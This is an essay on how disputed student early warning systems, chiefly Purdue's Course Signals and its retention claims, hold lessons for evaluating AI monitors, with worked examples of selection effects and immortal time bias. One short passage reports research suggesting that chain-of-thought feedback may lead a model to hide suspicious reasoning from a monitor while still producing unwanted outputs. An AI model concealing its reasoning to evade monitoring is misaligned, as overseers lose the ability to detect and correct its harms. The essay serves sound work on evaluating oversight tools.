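# What disputed early warning systems in education teach about testing AI monitors

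## What early warning systems do, and what it means for one to work

An early warning system in education predicts which students are at risk of failing or leaving and alerts someone who can act. Many American schools and universities adopted these tools after 2007, at first to raise graduation rates and later also to reduce absence. Their promoters reported large benefits. Other researchers then challenged the figures, re-analysed the records and ran randomised trials, with mixed and often null results.

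The dispute is also relevant to AI monitors. These are programs that score an AI system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and flag those that look harmful or unauthorised, so that a person or another program can step in. As with the school systems, a prediction produces a warning, and someone or something has to turn the warning into a better result. People who evaluate monitors can therefore make the same mistakes as people who evaluated the school systems.

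### From data to outcome

A school starts with data it already holds, such as attendance, marks and disciplinary records. A statistical model, or a simple rule, turns each student's data into a risk score. The school or the vendor sets a cut-off, and a score past it produces an alert, which may be a message to a teacher or a coloured label on a screen. Somebody then chooses an intervention, such as a phone call home, a meeting or extra tutoring. The outcome the school wants, usually graduation, comes months or years later.

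In Pasco County, Florida, for example, a dashboard links each student's attendance, academic and behaviour records, and the warning system sends its alerts to teachers and social workers, as Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research describes in *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*

Two studies published in 2007, one from Chicago and one from Philadelphia, did much to shape today's early warning systems. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces the boom in these systems to those studies. The Philadelphia study, *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path* (Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver, 2007), followed almost 13,000 students from sixth grade, at about age 11 or 12, until a year after they should have finished high school. The researchers wanted warning signs that any school already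 had on file. They counted a sign as good if about 75% or more of the students who showed it failed to graduate from the district, and if it identified about 10% or more of all future non-graduates.

Attending school 80% of the time or less, failing maths and failing English each passed both tests. An unsatisfactory behaviour mark fell a little short on the first test, at 71%, but the researchers kept it because half of all future non-graduates had one. Fifth-grade test scores were poor predictors. Among students with none of the four flags, 56% graduated on time or a year late, compared with 7% of those with all four. Attendance, behaviour and coursework became the "ABC" indicators that most later systems are based on.

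By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of American public high schools had an early warning system, according to a survey of 2,142 schools that the U.S. Department of Education published in 2016. The survey covered how schools used the systems but not how well they worked. The department noted that very few studies had examined the systems' own effect on graduation, so half the country's high schools had adopted them largely on the strength of their predictions. Education Week (2024) later reported that 70% of school districts had early warning systems, making them the most common measure against chronic absence (missing at least a tenth of the school year). K-12 Dive described what appears to be the same survey, of 190 districts, and reported that 23% of the districts said none of their measures against absence had been particularly effective.

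### Three questions

An early warning system can "work" in three senses. Its score can predict which students will leave, its alerts can change what people do, and what people do can change the outcome. Evidence on one of these is often presented as if it settled the others.

Recall and the false positive rate describe most of what matters about prediction. Recall is the share of truly at-risk cases that a system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of not-at-risk cases that it flags. In the Philadelphia counts, 6,875 of 12,037 students did not graduate from the district, and 4,110 of those had at least one flag, so recall was 60%. Of the 5,162 who did graduate, 1,662 had at least one flag, so the false positive rate was 32%. Raising the cut-off lowers both numbers. If the schools had waited for two flags before raising an alert, the false positive rate would have dropped to about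 8% and recall to 27%. The right cut-off depends on how bad it is to miss a student and how bad it is to raise a needless alert.

The department's survey gives some reason to doubt how well schools respond to alerts. The most common responses were a meeting of teachers and administrators (85% of schools with a system), a meeting with parents (83%) and an individual plan (82%). Only 37% assigned an adult mentor. The person in charge of the system most often checked the data weekly, and 51% of the schools said they only sometimes or rarely coordinated the system with their other forms of support. Staff may also learn nothing new from an alert. *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* (Sparks, 2024) cites Marcia Davis of Johns Hopkins University, who has evaluated several systems, as saying that schools are often already aware of students with several warning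 flags.

The same article reports a study of one large urban district by Yusuf Canbolat, a fellow at Harvard. The district's system identified students with severe attendance problems, but attendance improved only among students from higher-income families who were already chronically absent. The system also flagged students who had missed between 4% and 10% of class time, and their attendance did not improve. Canbolat did not study why, but he suspected that staff, faced with so many absent students, had concentrated on the worst cases. He also noted that a warning does little to help a student who misses school to work or look after siblings.

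### A perfect predictor with no effect

An early warning system could predict perfectly which students will leave school before graduating and still not increase the number who graduate. In a school of 100 students, 20 of whom will leave, it might flag exactly those 20, giving it a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. If a counsellor then phones each of them but the calls change nothing in their lives, all 20 will still leave.

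An accurate prediction is enough to guide a decision when people already know what effect the response will have. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, use the example of an umbrella. Everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry, so a rain forecast is all anyone needs to decide whether to carry one. Nobody has the same knowledge of what a phone call does for a student who is about to drop out, so someone has to measure its effect.

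The measurement needs a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same student without the intervention. Write Y(1) for a student's outcome if the school acts on an alert, counting 1 for graduating and 0 for not, and Y(0) for the outcome of that same student if it does not. The average effect is then

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the students in question. In the imaginary school, Y(1) and Y(0) are both 0 for each of the 20 flagged students and both 1 for each of the other 80, so the average effect is zero. Had the calls kept five students in school, it would have been 0.05, or five percentage points on the graduation rate.

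Raji and colleagues distinguish the decision to help a given student from the policy of introducing a scoring system. Tutoring may help a great deal while the alert system adds nothing, if teachers would have sent the same students to tutoring anyway. A school considering an alert system needs to know the effect of introducing the system.

Recall limits how much benefit a system can have. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) derive this limit for hospital alerts in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*. If old records contain no response to the alerts, the system could prevent at most the number of bad outcomes it would have flagged, since an alert cannot help a patient who never triggers one. The number it actually prevents is that maximum multiplied by the share of those outcomes that the response averts, which is zero if the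 response is useless. In Philadelphia, the maximum is 4,110 students, so a response that saved one in ten of them would yield 411 more graduates.

Even for ranking two systems, recall is reliable only if the response helps everyone equally. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models with identical recall. One finds patients who are too ill for treatment to help, and the other finds patients who would recover with treatment, so only the second is worth much. Schools face the same choice, usually without noticing, when they send help to the students at highest risk rather than to those who would benefit most. There can be good reasons to put the worst-off first, but that is a different aim from preventing as many dropouts as possible.

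### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for one student, because the school either acted or did not. Evaluators have to estimate the missing outcome from other students, and the obvious candidates are students or schools without the system. In one such comparison, Frontline Education's *Student Engagement & Attendance* reports that 14% of students are chronically absent in districts that track early warning indicators, against 21% in districts that do not. The company sells software to schools, but a bigger problem than its commercial interest is that districts that track indicators may also have more money, steadier staff or families with fewer troubles. Any of these could produce the gap even if the indicators had no effect.

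A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who ended up in them rather than from what was done to them. It can make a tool look better or worse than it is. In Wisconsin, districts with below-average graduation rates used the state's system most, so simply comparing districts by their use of it could make a helpful tool look harmful. The best-known dispute over selection effects in early warning systems concerns Purdue University's comparison of users and non-users of Course Signals, its system for undergraduates.

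### The prevented harm that looks like a false alarm

If the school of 100 students had a response that always succeeded, the system would flag the same 20 students, the school would help them, and all 20 would graduate. An analyst comparing the alerts with the outcomes would find 20 predictions of dropout and no dropouts, so every alert would count as a false positive. The same analysis would give the system a perfect record in the school where the phone calls did nothing.

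The student who was helped and graduated thus counts as a wrong prediction, and the better the help, the worse the system appears. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy. Hospitals have the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that when a model rates a patient as high-risk, clinicians are more likely to give preventive treatment, which alters the event the model was meant to predict.

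The confusion can also damage the system. Developers usually refit a model on recent data. Once people have acted on the model's scores, those data reflect both students' risk and the help they received. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the resulting bias. If most students with failing marks and long absences graduate because the school helped them, a refitted model could give similar students lower risk scores. The school would then stop helping the kind of students its help had worked for.

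Steady accuracy doesn't show that a system helps students either. If teachers treat a flag as a reason to give up on a student, flagged students may leave, which makes the predictions come true and keeps measured accuracy high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines this situation, in which a model continues to perform well after deployment while its use does harm. Accuracy measured after people start to respond is therefore a poor guide to benefit, whether it rises, falls or holds steady. An evaluator needs some cases in which the program computed a score and nobody acted on it. Schuler and colleagues point out that alert systems are well suited to this, because the program can run for everyone with its alerts switched off for one group.

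### How an AI monitor compares

AI monitors, such as those OpenAI runs over its own models, can operate at several points. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing hardware, the user's inputs, the model's internal computations, its outputs, and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. After a monitor flags something, a developer can log the event, filter or change the content, trigger a failsafe, or hand control to a person. These steps are fairly similar to those in a student early warning system, with some important exceptions.

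| Step | Student early warning system | AI monitor | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Attendance, behaviour, coursework | Inputs, reasoning, outputs, actions | The model may respond to being monitored |
| Risk score | Chance of failing or leaving | Chance that the content or action is harmful | The harms are much rarer |
| Alert | Label or message to staff | Flag to a reviewer or another program | It may need an answer in seconds |
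| Intervention | Call, meeting, tutoring | Blocked answer, paused run, human review | It may be automatic |
| Outcome | Graduation, absence | Harm that occurs or does not | Often nobody sees what a blocked request would have led to |

When an outcome is rarer, a larger share of alerts is false, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. More than half of the Philadelphia students failed to graduate, so 71% of alerts were correct despite a false positive rate of 32%. Suppose that 100 in a million conversations with an AI system are harmful. A monitor with the Philadelphia recall and false positive rate would flag 60 of them, along with about 320,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 false alarms for every 60 true ones. That might be tolerable if each alert takes a few seconds of computing to check, but unworkable if each takes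 an hour of an expert's time.

An automatic response avoids one weak point of the school systems, which is that a busy counsellor has to act on the alert. Blocking an answer certainly changes what the user receives, but it may not prevent harm, because the user may rephrase the request or find the same material elsewhere. If the request was harmless, the user also loses an answer they should have received.

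The least familiar difference is that an AI model's reaction to being monitored can change the evidence the monitor relies on. A school's attendance register goes on recording absences, even though students may resent being labelled. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that feedback based on a model's chain of thought may lead the model to hide suspicious reasoning while still producing the unwanted outputs. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then raise fewer alerts with no fall in harm, and a recall figure from before the feedback began would no longer apply.

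## The comparison of users and non-users at Purdue

John Campbell, an associate vice president at Purdue University, a large public university in Indiana, led the development of Course Signals. Purdue tried the system on nearly 2,000 students between 2006 and 2008, then launched it in autumn 2009 for more than 11,000 students in introductory courses, according to Purdue University's *Signals tells students how they're doing even before the test* (2009). The university later published results on students' grades and on whether students stayed enrolled. The enrolment results made Course Signals famous, although they came from the weaker comparison.

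### How Course Signals worked

The program used more than 20 pieces of data about each student. Some came from the student's past, such as school marks and admission test scores. Others were the student's grades so far in the course and signs of effort on its website, such as whether the student had opened a reading or done the practice problems. The strongest predictors on the website were logins, assignments handed in, grades and posts in online discussions, according to e-Literate, an education technology blog that followed the story for years. The program compared each of these with the class average, because never posting online is not a sign of trouble if the instructor holds no online discussions.

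The resulting risk score set the color of a traffic light on the student's course page. Red meant the student was likely to fail, yellow meant there might be a problem, and green meant the student was likely to succeed. The lights could appear from the second week of term, often before the first test.

Campbell's team believed that struggling first-year students often don't know when they need help or how to get it, so the intervention was a series of increasingly insistent messages from the instructor, urging them to visit a tutoring centre or help session. Instructors chose whether to adopt Course Signals, and those who did had to run the model by hand before they could send any messages (Ferguson, 2016, *Course Signals*).

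Instructors also differed in how much they used the system. In a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, Matthew Pistilli, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Bethune of Purdue reported an average of 2.3 rounds of messages per course, compared with 4.8 to 6.2 in the courses they considered successful. They took this as a reason to send messages early and often. The difference could equally mean that the most committed instructors sent more messages and also taught better.

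### Grades before and after adoption

Purdue's first published figures had no comparison group. The university reported that 67% of pilot students with a yellow or red light improved their effort and their grade, as did 78% of those with a red light. Some students who start a course badly will recover without any warning, so these percentages are weak evidence that the lights helped. Purdue described the pilot as a double-blind study, but students could see their own lights, so it is unclear how they could have been blinded.

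The 2012 article made a better comparison, between the grades in each Signals course and those of an earlier class that took the same course with the same professor at the same time of year.

| Course | Students, before / with Signals | A or B, before | A or B, with Signals | D or F, before | D or F, with Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 486 / 297 | 30.45% | 56.9% | 31.07% | 13.8% |
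| Psychology | 2,445 / 2,263 | 56.31% | 65.16% | 19.42% | 13.69% |
| Agronomy | 78 / 78 | 69.86% | 80.77% | 4.11% | 2.56% |

Chance can't explain the gains in statistics or psychology, but the agronomy classes were so small that a gap of 11 percentage points could easily arise by chance. *Course Signals*, a set of slides by Campbell and Arnold, reports that across all the courses, 68% of students with Signals earned an A or B, compared with 57% of students without it.

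The publicity used the best result. Campus Technology's *Purdue University* (2011), a profile for an innovation award, reported "up to 26.45 percent more A or B grades". That number exactly matches the percentage-point gap in the statistics course. The psychology course had more than seven times as many students with Signals as the statistics course, and its gain was about 9 points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new tool from the effects of other changes between the two classes. An instructor who starts using Course Signals may also rewrite the exam or add help sessions in the same year. The instructor also sent the warnings, and so knew which class received them.

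Mike Caulfield, who worked on online and blended teaching at Washington State University Vancouver, found that retention at Purdue rose even among students who took no Signals course and so got no warnings from it. Of those who entered in 2007, 73% were still at the university two years later, compared with 82% of those who entered in 2009. This suggests that a good deal was changing at Purdue, and Caulfield concluded in *Course Signals and Analytics* that a 2010 class would probably do better than a 2008 class with or without the tool.

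He was assuming that the kind of student coming to Purdue had not changed much, but it probably had. Purdue University's *Purdue achieves record student success* describes eight straight years of rising test scores and preparedness among first-year students, which seem to overlap with the growth of Signals. This would also weaken the grade comparison, since better-prepared students should earn better grades.

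Retention and grades are different outcomes, and a campus-wide drift of nine points would not by itself lift one statistics course by 26. But it does make the nine points in psychology hard to interpret. Purdue could have reduced the doubt by checking grades over the same years in courses that never adopted Signals. If grades had risen by five points in those courses and by eleven in the Signals courses, about six points could have been attributed to the tool. The published tables contain no such comparison.

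Critics of Purdue's enrolment figures mostly did not dispute the grade results. Caulfield (2013), in *Purdue Course Signals Data Issue Explainer*, wrote that the grade results should stand, and e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* called them important. They do not have the main fault of the enrolment figures, because a class list includes everyone who took the course, however long they later stayed at Purdue. But they are still open to the objection Caulfield had raised a year earlier. He also suggested that students might have raised their marks in Signals courses by studying less for other courses. If so, the university as a whole would gain less than the table implies.

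### Retention by number of Signals courses

The Purdue researchers measured retention among students who entered in autumn 2007, grouped by how many Signals courses they had taken. They counted students as retained if they were still enrolled or had graduated.

| Signals courses | Students | Average SAT score | Retained after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Graduated within 4 years |
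|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 1155 | 83.44% | 73.14% | 70.47% | 69.40% | 41.20% |
| One | 1,311 | 1133 | 96.57% | 94.13% | 89.70% | 86.50% | about 46% |
| Two or more | 207 | 1102 | 97.58% | 98.55% | 96.62% | 93.24% | 38.65% |

Purdue reported that 45.27% of students who took at least one Signals course graduated within four years, which implies a rate of about 46% for those who took exactly one. The average scores on the SAT, a college admission test, come from Campbell and Arnold's slides.

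Pistilli and his co-authors wrote that "using Course Signals positively affects student retention". The gap they had measured, however, combines two things. With Y(1) and Y(0) again standing for a student's outcomes with and without the intervention,

observed gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The vertical bar means "among". The first term is the effect of Signals on the students who used it. The term in brackets is the selection effect, which would have existed even without Signals.

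After one year, retention was about 13 points higher among students with one Signals course than among students with none. The table doesn't show how much of this gap Signals caused. It could be the whole gap, if only 83% of the one-course students would have stayed at Purdue without Signals, the same rate as non-users, or none of it, if 97% would have stayed anyway.

The SAT scores give Purdue some support. Students who took Signals courses had lower average scores than those who took none, so they were not simply the stronger students. If admission scores were the only other difference between the groups, the users would probably have left more often than non-users without Signals, and the true benefit would be larger than 13 points.

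The groups also differed in how long their members had been at Purdue, which matters much more here. The researchers counted Signals courses over a student's whole career. A student who left after one semester had only that semester to take one, while a student who stayed four years had eight. Staying enrolled therefore made students more likely to be counted as users, whether or not the lights helped them.

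The timing of the rollout makes this worse. When Purdue launched Signals widely in autumn 2009, the 2007 entrants were starting their third year. Any who first took a Signals course that autumn had already completed two years without it, yet the table counts those years in favour of Signals. Caulfield noticed the counting problem in 2012, and Alfred Essa of the publisher McGraw-Hill Education later built a simulation that supported him.

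The group with two or more courses was also so small that one student changes its retention rate by about half a percentage point. The rate rose from 97.58% to 98.55% between the first and second years because the number of students enrolled went from 202 to 204, presumably when a couple who had been away came back.

The same group had the lowest four-year graduation rate, 38.65% compared with 41.20% for students who took no Signals course. Purdue's researchers wrote that they were "not alarmed" and gave three reasons. First, Signals ran mostly in large introductory courses, which better-prepared students often skip because they arrive with credit or test out, so students who had to take several of these courses would need longer to finish. Second, students often change majors, which also adds time. Third, many Purdue degrees are designed to take five years. The researchers expected this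 group to overtake the others once five-year rates were available.

Their explanation is reasonable, and it fits the group's lower SAT scores and the large share still enrolled for a fifth year. The shortfall is also only about five students, so it is poor evidence that Signals did harm. But in giving this explanation, the researchers accept that students with two Signals courses differed from the rest in preparation and in the courses they had to take. They used those differences to explain an unfavourable number, yet still credited Signals with the favourable ones.

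### The 21% claim

By 2013, six years had passed since the 2007 entrants started at Purdue. On 25 September, Purdue Today (2013), the university's newsletter, announced that Signals "has increased six-year graduation rates by 21.48 percent". The notice didn't give the two rates behind that figure, so it is unclear whether it meant percentage points or a proportional rise. Percentage points seem more likely, given how Purdue's grade gains had appeared in print.

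According to the press release, which DSC reproduced on a technology blog in *Purdue software boosts graduation rate 21 percent* (2013), the figure compared students who had taken at least two Signals courses with students who had taken none. For students with just one course, the gain was 20.87 percent. Pistilli nevertheless said that "two courses is the magic number", as Caulfield quoted in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013) on his blog, Hapgood. Pistilli theorized that students who hear the same advice from two instructors in different subjects can better connect their results with their habits, and that the change then lasts for the rest of their studies.

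The theory is plausible, but there was almost no difference for it to explain. The second course added 0.61 to the gain. If that figure is in percentage points and the group still had about 207 members, it amounts to roughly one extra graduate.

The size of the claim mattered to universities deciding what to buy. Caulfield noted that personal coaching programmes had shown gains of 10–15%, so the claimed 21% put Course Signals well ahead of most other things a university could buy. He had looked into the research because his previous employer was considering the product. John Whitmer wrote in a comment on Caulfield's explainer that he often cited Purdue's work because he could find no other study with data on how such a system affected retention.

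Purdue had a commercial partner well before the 21% figure appeared. Purdue University's *Purdue and SunGard Higher Education to deliver Signals* (2009) announced plans for a product and repeated the pilot results. When the software company SunGard released it nationally, Purdue's chief information officer said it could raise performance by an average of one letter grade "for many students" (Purdue University, *Purdue-developed student intervention tech available nationally*). SunGard staff advertised a demonstration by saying that the product was improving retention (Wagner and Wysoski, *Course Signals and Student Success*). SunGard's education business later became Ellucian, which continued to sell Course Signals. By 2013 its competitors Blackboard and Desire2Learn offered many of the same features (Straumsheim, 2013, *Student retention software comes under microscope*).

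Journalists and bloggers repeated the claim with few questions. eCampus News' *Purdue* reported that the program had "proved highly effective". An academic blog at the City University of New York announced in the headline of its post *Signals* that the program improves graduation rates. In July 2014 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Course Signals raised the chance of staying another year from 83% to 97%, which are the one-year rates for non-users and users in Purdue's table. The challenge to the figures had been public for months by then, as Feldstein (2014) complained in *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals*.

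The claim also changed as it was repeated. Ferguson's 2016 summary, which does mention the dispute, reports a 21% improvement in retention for students who took at least one Signals course, whereas Purdue's headline claim was about graduation among students who took at least two.

Two years after the challenge, Purdue spokesman Steve Tally was still citing graduation rates 20% higher for students who had taken at least two courses with Signals. e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition* quotes him calling the figures "raw data" and saying the effect was "so much stronger after two courses with Signals rather than one".

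## How a simulation showed that staying enrolled can look like a benefit

Mike Caulfield first questioned Purdue's enrolment figures in August 2012, at the end of a fairly friendly blog post about Course Signals. He asked whether a student who stayed for two semesters was more likely to have taken two or more Signals courses than one who dropped out after the first. He said he had only skimmed the paper, and asked readers whether the researchers had allowed for this difference. He still had no answer in September 2013, when Purdue announced a 21% rise in graduation rates.

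If he was right, the researchers had cause and effect the wrong way round, and students took more Signals courses because they stayed.

People who have had many car accidents live longer, on average, than people who have had few, because every extra year of life is another chance to have an accident. Caulfield made this comparison in *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue*. To test whether accidents lengthen life, a researcher could take a group of 40-year-olds and see whether those with more accidents are more likely to reach 41. Similarly, a university could take students who finished their first year and count how many started the second. Caulfield suspected that Purdue had instead divided the number of second-year students by the number who started the first year, including those who left before they had much chance to take a Signals course.

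### The arithmetic of taking more courses

Suppose 1,000 students enter a university where a quarter of all courses use Signals, and Signals has no effect on anyone. Of these students, 200 take four courses in their first semester and then leave. The other 800 take five courses in each of two semesters, ten in all. The course loads and the 25% adoption rate come from Caulfield's September 2013 post on Hapgood, but the numbers of students are invented.

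If each course has the same independent chance p of being a Signals course, the chance that a student who takes n courses gets exactly k Signals courses is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n courses they are. For a student who leaves after four courses, the chances are:

- no Signals courses: 0.75^4 = 0.316
- exactly one: 4 × 0.25 × 0.75^3 = 0.422
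- two or more: 1 − 0.316 − 0.422 = 0.262

For a student who stays for ten courses, they are:

- no Signals courses: 0.75^10 = 0.056
- exactly one: 10 × 0.25 × 0.75^9 = 0.188
- two or more: 1 − 0.056 − 0.188 = 0.756

Multiplying the first set by 200 and the second by 800 gives the expected number of students in each group. Rounding makes the leavers add up to 199.

| Signals courses | Leave | Stay | Share who stay |
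|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 45 | 42% |
| One | 84 | 150 | 64% |
| Two or more | 52 | 605 | 92% |

Students with two or more Signals courses are 50 percentage points more likely to stay than students with none, although Signals had no effect on any of them. In the table, the share of students who stay also rises with the number of Signals courses they took. Researchers often read such a dose-response pattern as a sign of cause, but here it arises only because the students who stayed had ten chances to take a Signals course and the others had four.

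Caulfield got one figure wrong in his own version. He put an early leaver's chance of having taken two Signals courses at about 16%, but it is 21% for exactly two and 26% for two or more. His other figures were right, and the error hardly affects his argument, because 26% is still far below the 76% for students who stay.

Course load can have the same effect even if nobody leaves mid-year. Caulfield had noticed that at Keene State College, students who took three courses a semester were less likely to continue than students who took five. If 15% of courses use Signals, students taking three courses a semester will average 0.9 Signals courses a year, and those taking five will average 1.5.

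### Caulfield's test

Caulfield also made a prediction he could check. He expected that as Signals spread to more courses, having taken one Signals course would stop predicting that a student would stay. When 5% of courses use Signals, a student who leaves after four courses has a 17% chance of having taken exactly one Signals course. When 25% of courses use it, the chance is 42%, so having taken one becomes common among students who drop out.

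Purdue's figures seemed consistent with the simulation. Among students who entered in 2007, when few courses used Signals, 97% of those who took one Signals course returned for a second year, compared with 83% of those who took none. Among 2009 entrants, students who took one Signals course were about one percentage point less likely to return than those who took none, while those who took two or more were still more likely to return. If Signals caused the 2007 gap, it is hard to see why a single course would have stopped helping students who entered two years later.

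However, Caulfield's simple model doesn't quite predict this. Reworking the example with 5% adoption gives retention of 75% for students with no Signals courses, 88% for those with one and 96% for those with two or more. So as adoption rises from 5% to 25%, retention for students with one course does fall from above the overall average of 80% to below it. But it falls further for students with no Signals courses, and the gap between the two groups grows from 13 points to 22.

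The reason is easiest to see in odds, which here means the number of students who stay for each one who leaves. Dividing the odds for students with one Signals course by the odds for students with none gives

odds ratio = [10p / (1 − p)] ÷ [4p / (1 − p)] = 10/4 = 2.5

The adoption rate p cancels out, so students with one Signals course will look better than students with none, however widely the university uses Signals. Something else must have closed the gap for the 2009 entrants.

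A likely explanation is that well-prepared students often skipped the introductory courses where Signals mainly ran, as Purdue's researchers had noted in EDUCAUSE. When few courses used Signals, most students had taken none of them, whatever their preparation. Once Signals was common, well-prepared students who had skipped the introductory courses would have made up a larger share of those with no Signals courses. If 200 such students join the imaginary university, take no Signals courses, and 190 of them stay, retention among students with no Signals courses rises from 42% to 76%, above the 64% for students with one, even though Signals still has no effect on anyone.

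The 2009 figures are therefore compatible with a useless tool, but only if there was also a second selection effect. This makes Caulfield's test less decisive than he believed, though he had thought of similar explanations in 2012, such as remedial classes using Signals or subjects with high retention avoiding it.

The simple model also produces a smaller gap than the one in 2007. The odds ratio between students with one Signals course and students with none was about 5.6 after one year, more than twice the 2.5 in the example. But the example covers only a year of courses, and Purdue counted Signals courses over a student's whole career. At five courses a semester, a student who stays for four years takes 40 courses, while one who leaves during or after the first year has taken five to ten. This difference in the number of courses would give an odds ratio between four and eight, which could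 account for the whole gap. The estimate is rough because Signals was more common in introductory courses, which would lower the ratio, but also spread to more courses over time, which would raise it.

### Essa's chocolates

In October 2013, Alfred Essa of McGraw-Hill Education turned Caulfield's rough calculation into a computer simulation. According to e-Literate, he replaced "took a class using Course Signals" in Purdue's findings with "were given a chocolate". The simulated students stayed or left for reasons unrelated to chocolate. Essa compared the retention of students who had received no chocolates, at least one, and two or more. He included the last group because Purdue had called two the "magic number".

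The simulation produced the same pattern as Purdue's results. Students who received more chocolates had higher retention simply because they had been at college longer. Essa concluded that "you can't improve retention rates by giving students chocolates."

Essa had worked at Desire2Learn, where he helped design a competing early warning system. He did not see his result as a reason to condemn such systems, including his own. He told Straumsheim that they were meant to help students do well in a course, and that it was "a huge leap" from there to claiming that they directly improved retention.

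A simulation like Essa's can prove that a useless tool could produce the pattern Purdue found, but not that Purdue's tool was useless. Suppose Signals helps a little in the imaginary university. Among students who took at least one Signals course in their first semester and would otherwise have left, one in ten stays for the second semester because of it. That keeps about 14 more students out of 1,000, a gain many universities would welcome. Retention for none, one, and two or more Signals courses would then be 42%, 67% and 93%, instead of 42%, 64% and 92%. Anyone who saw only one of these sets of figures could not tell whether the tool worked.

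*What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About*, Caulfield's EDUCAUSE article, goes further and says the simulation explains the oddities in the data much better than Purdue's account did. This is fair for the general rise in retention with the number of Signals courses, but less convincing for the 2009 entrants who took one such course, because the simple version of the model does not reproduce their results.

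### Immortal time bias

Medical researchers call this mistake immortal time bias, the error of crediting an exposure with the time people had to survive to receive it. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* gives the example of a study that follows patients from the day they leave hospital and compares those who later receive a prescription with those who don't. Patients in the first group must have survived until they received the prescription. Patients who die in the first week mostly end up in the second group, whether or not the drug would have helped them.

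*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* describes a case with two periods, a constant risk and a treatment that does nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of living patients die in each period, and that half of those who survive the first period then start the drug. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die in the first period. Of the 900 survivors, 450 start the drug and 45 of them (10%) die. Another 45 die among the 450 who don't start it. Adding the 100 early deaths gives 145 deaths among 550 non-users, or 26%. The drug therefore appears to cut the risk of death by more than half, even though it has no effect.

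Enrolment plays the same role in Purdue's figures as survival does in some medical studies. One warning sign listed in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* is that researchers decided after follow-up had begun who counted as treated. Purdue did this when it sorted the 2007 entrants by the number of Signals courses they went on to take.

Like Purdue's researchers, many others have failed to adjust for immortal time bias. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of studies based on national cancer databases, which found that nearly 40% of the studies at risk of the bias had not adjusted for it.

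### How to repair the comparison

The simplest correction is to count exposure only up to a fixed date, then follow the people who are still there. Medical researchers call this a landmark analysis. In the imaginary university, the obvious date is the start of the first semester, when every student has registered for courses and nobody has left. Students who will later leave have registered for four courses, and the rest have registered for five.

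| Signals courses | Retention, all courses counted | Retention, first-semester courses only | Retention, first-semester courses only, equal course loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 75% | 80% |
| One | 64% | 79% | 80% |
| Two or more | 92% | 85% | 80% |

Counting only first-semester courses reduces the false benefit of taking two or more Signals courses from 50 percentage points to 10. The remaining 10 points arise because some students took four courses and others took five. If all the students had taken the same number, retention would be 80% in every group, as it should be for a tool that has no effect.

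Sometimes the date has to be later. Cancer researchers may choose six months after diagnosis, when most patients who will be treated have already been treated. They then exclude anyone who died earlier and count anyone treated later as untreated. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* advises choosing the date in advance, based on knowledge of the disease rather than the data. It also notes that the result applies only to people who survived until that date. This would be a serious drawback for Signals, because its warnings could start in the second week of term. An analysis that began at the end of the first semester would leave out students who had left despite an early warning, and would not count the benefit of keeping others enrolled until then.

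A late date can also bias the comparison against a tool that works. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* warns that restricting a study to survivors may introduce a new selection effect if the exposure influenced who survived. If Signals persuaded some struggling students to finish the semester, the analysis would count them as users, while similar students without Signals would already have left. The users would then be a weaker group than the non-users, and might have lower retention later.

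Another repair keeps everyone in the analysis and counts each person as a non-user until first exposed and as a user afterwards. In the drug example, the non-users would then include all 1,000 patients in the first period and the 450 untreated patients in the second. Their death rate would be 145 in 1,450 patient-periods, or 10%, the same as the users' rate. In each semester, researchers studying Signals would compare students who had already taken a Signals course with students who had not.

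They would need to keep the semesters separate, because students become users later in their studies, when the risk of leaving has changed. If 20% of the patients died in the first period and 5% in the second, pooling the periods would give a death rate of 16% for non-users and 5% for users, and the useless drug would look effective again. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* describes this problem, which arises when a statistical model assumes a constant risk. At Purdue the risk clearly fell over time. Of the 2007 entrants who never took a Signals course, about 17% were gone after one year, but the share still enrolled or graduated fell by only about one point between the third and fourth years.

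Caulfield proposed leaving out students who dropped out in their first semester and looking only at those with a full course load, which he thought would be "trivially easy". This would help a good deal, provided that Purdue also stopped counting Signals courses when follow-up began. Otherwise a student who left in the third year would still have had fewer chances to take a Signals course than a student who stayed for the fourth.

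None of these fixes would remove the differences between users and non-users in preparation, motivation or choice of subject. *Immortal time bias for life-long conditions in retrospective observational studies* sensibly concludes that, with health records, correcting for the bias doesn't guarantee an accurate result, but ignoring it is worse.

### Purdue's reply

Purdue never published a corrected analysis. Matthew Pistilli defended the retention claim to Straumsheim in November 2013, but agreed that more research was needed. He called the work "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and added, "There's nothing else to it." Caulfield reasonably took this to mean that the researchers had not adjusted for how long students stayed.

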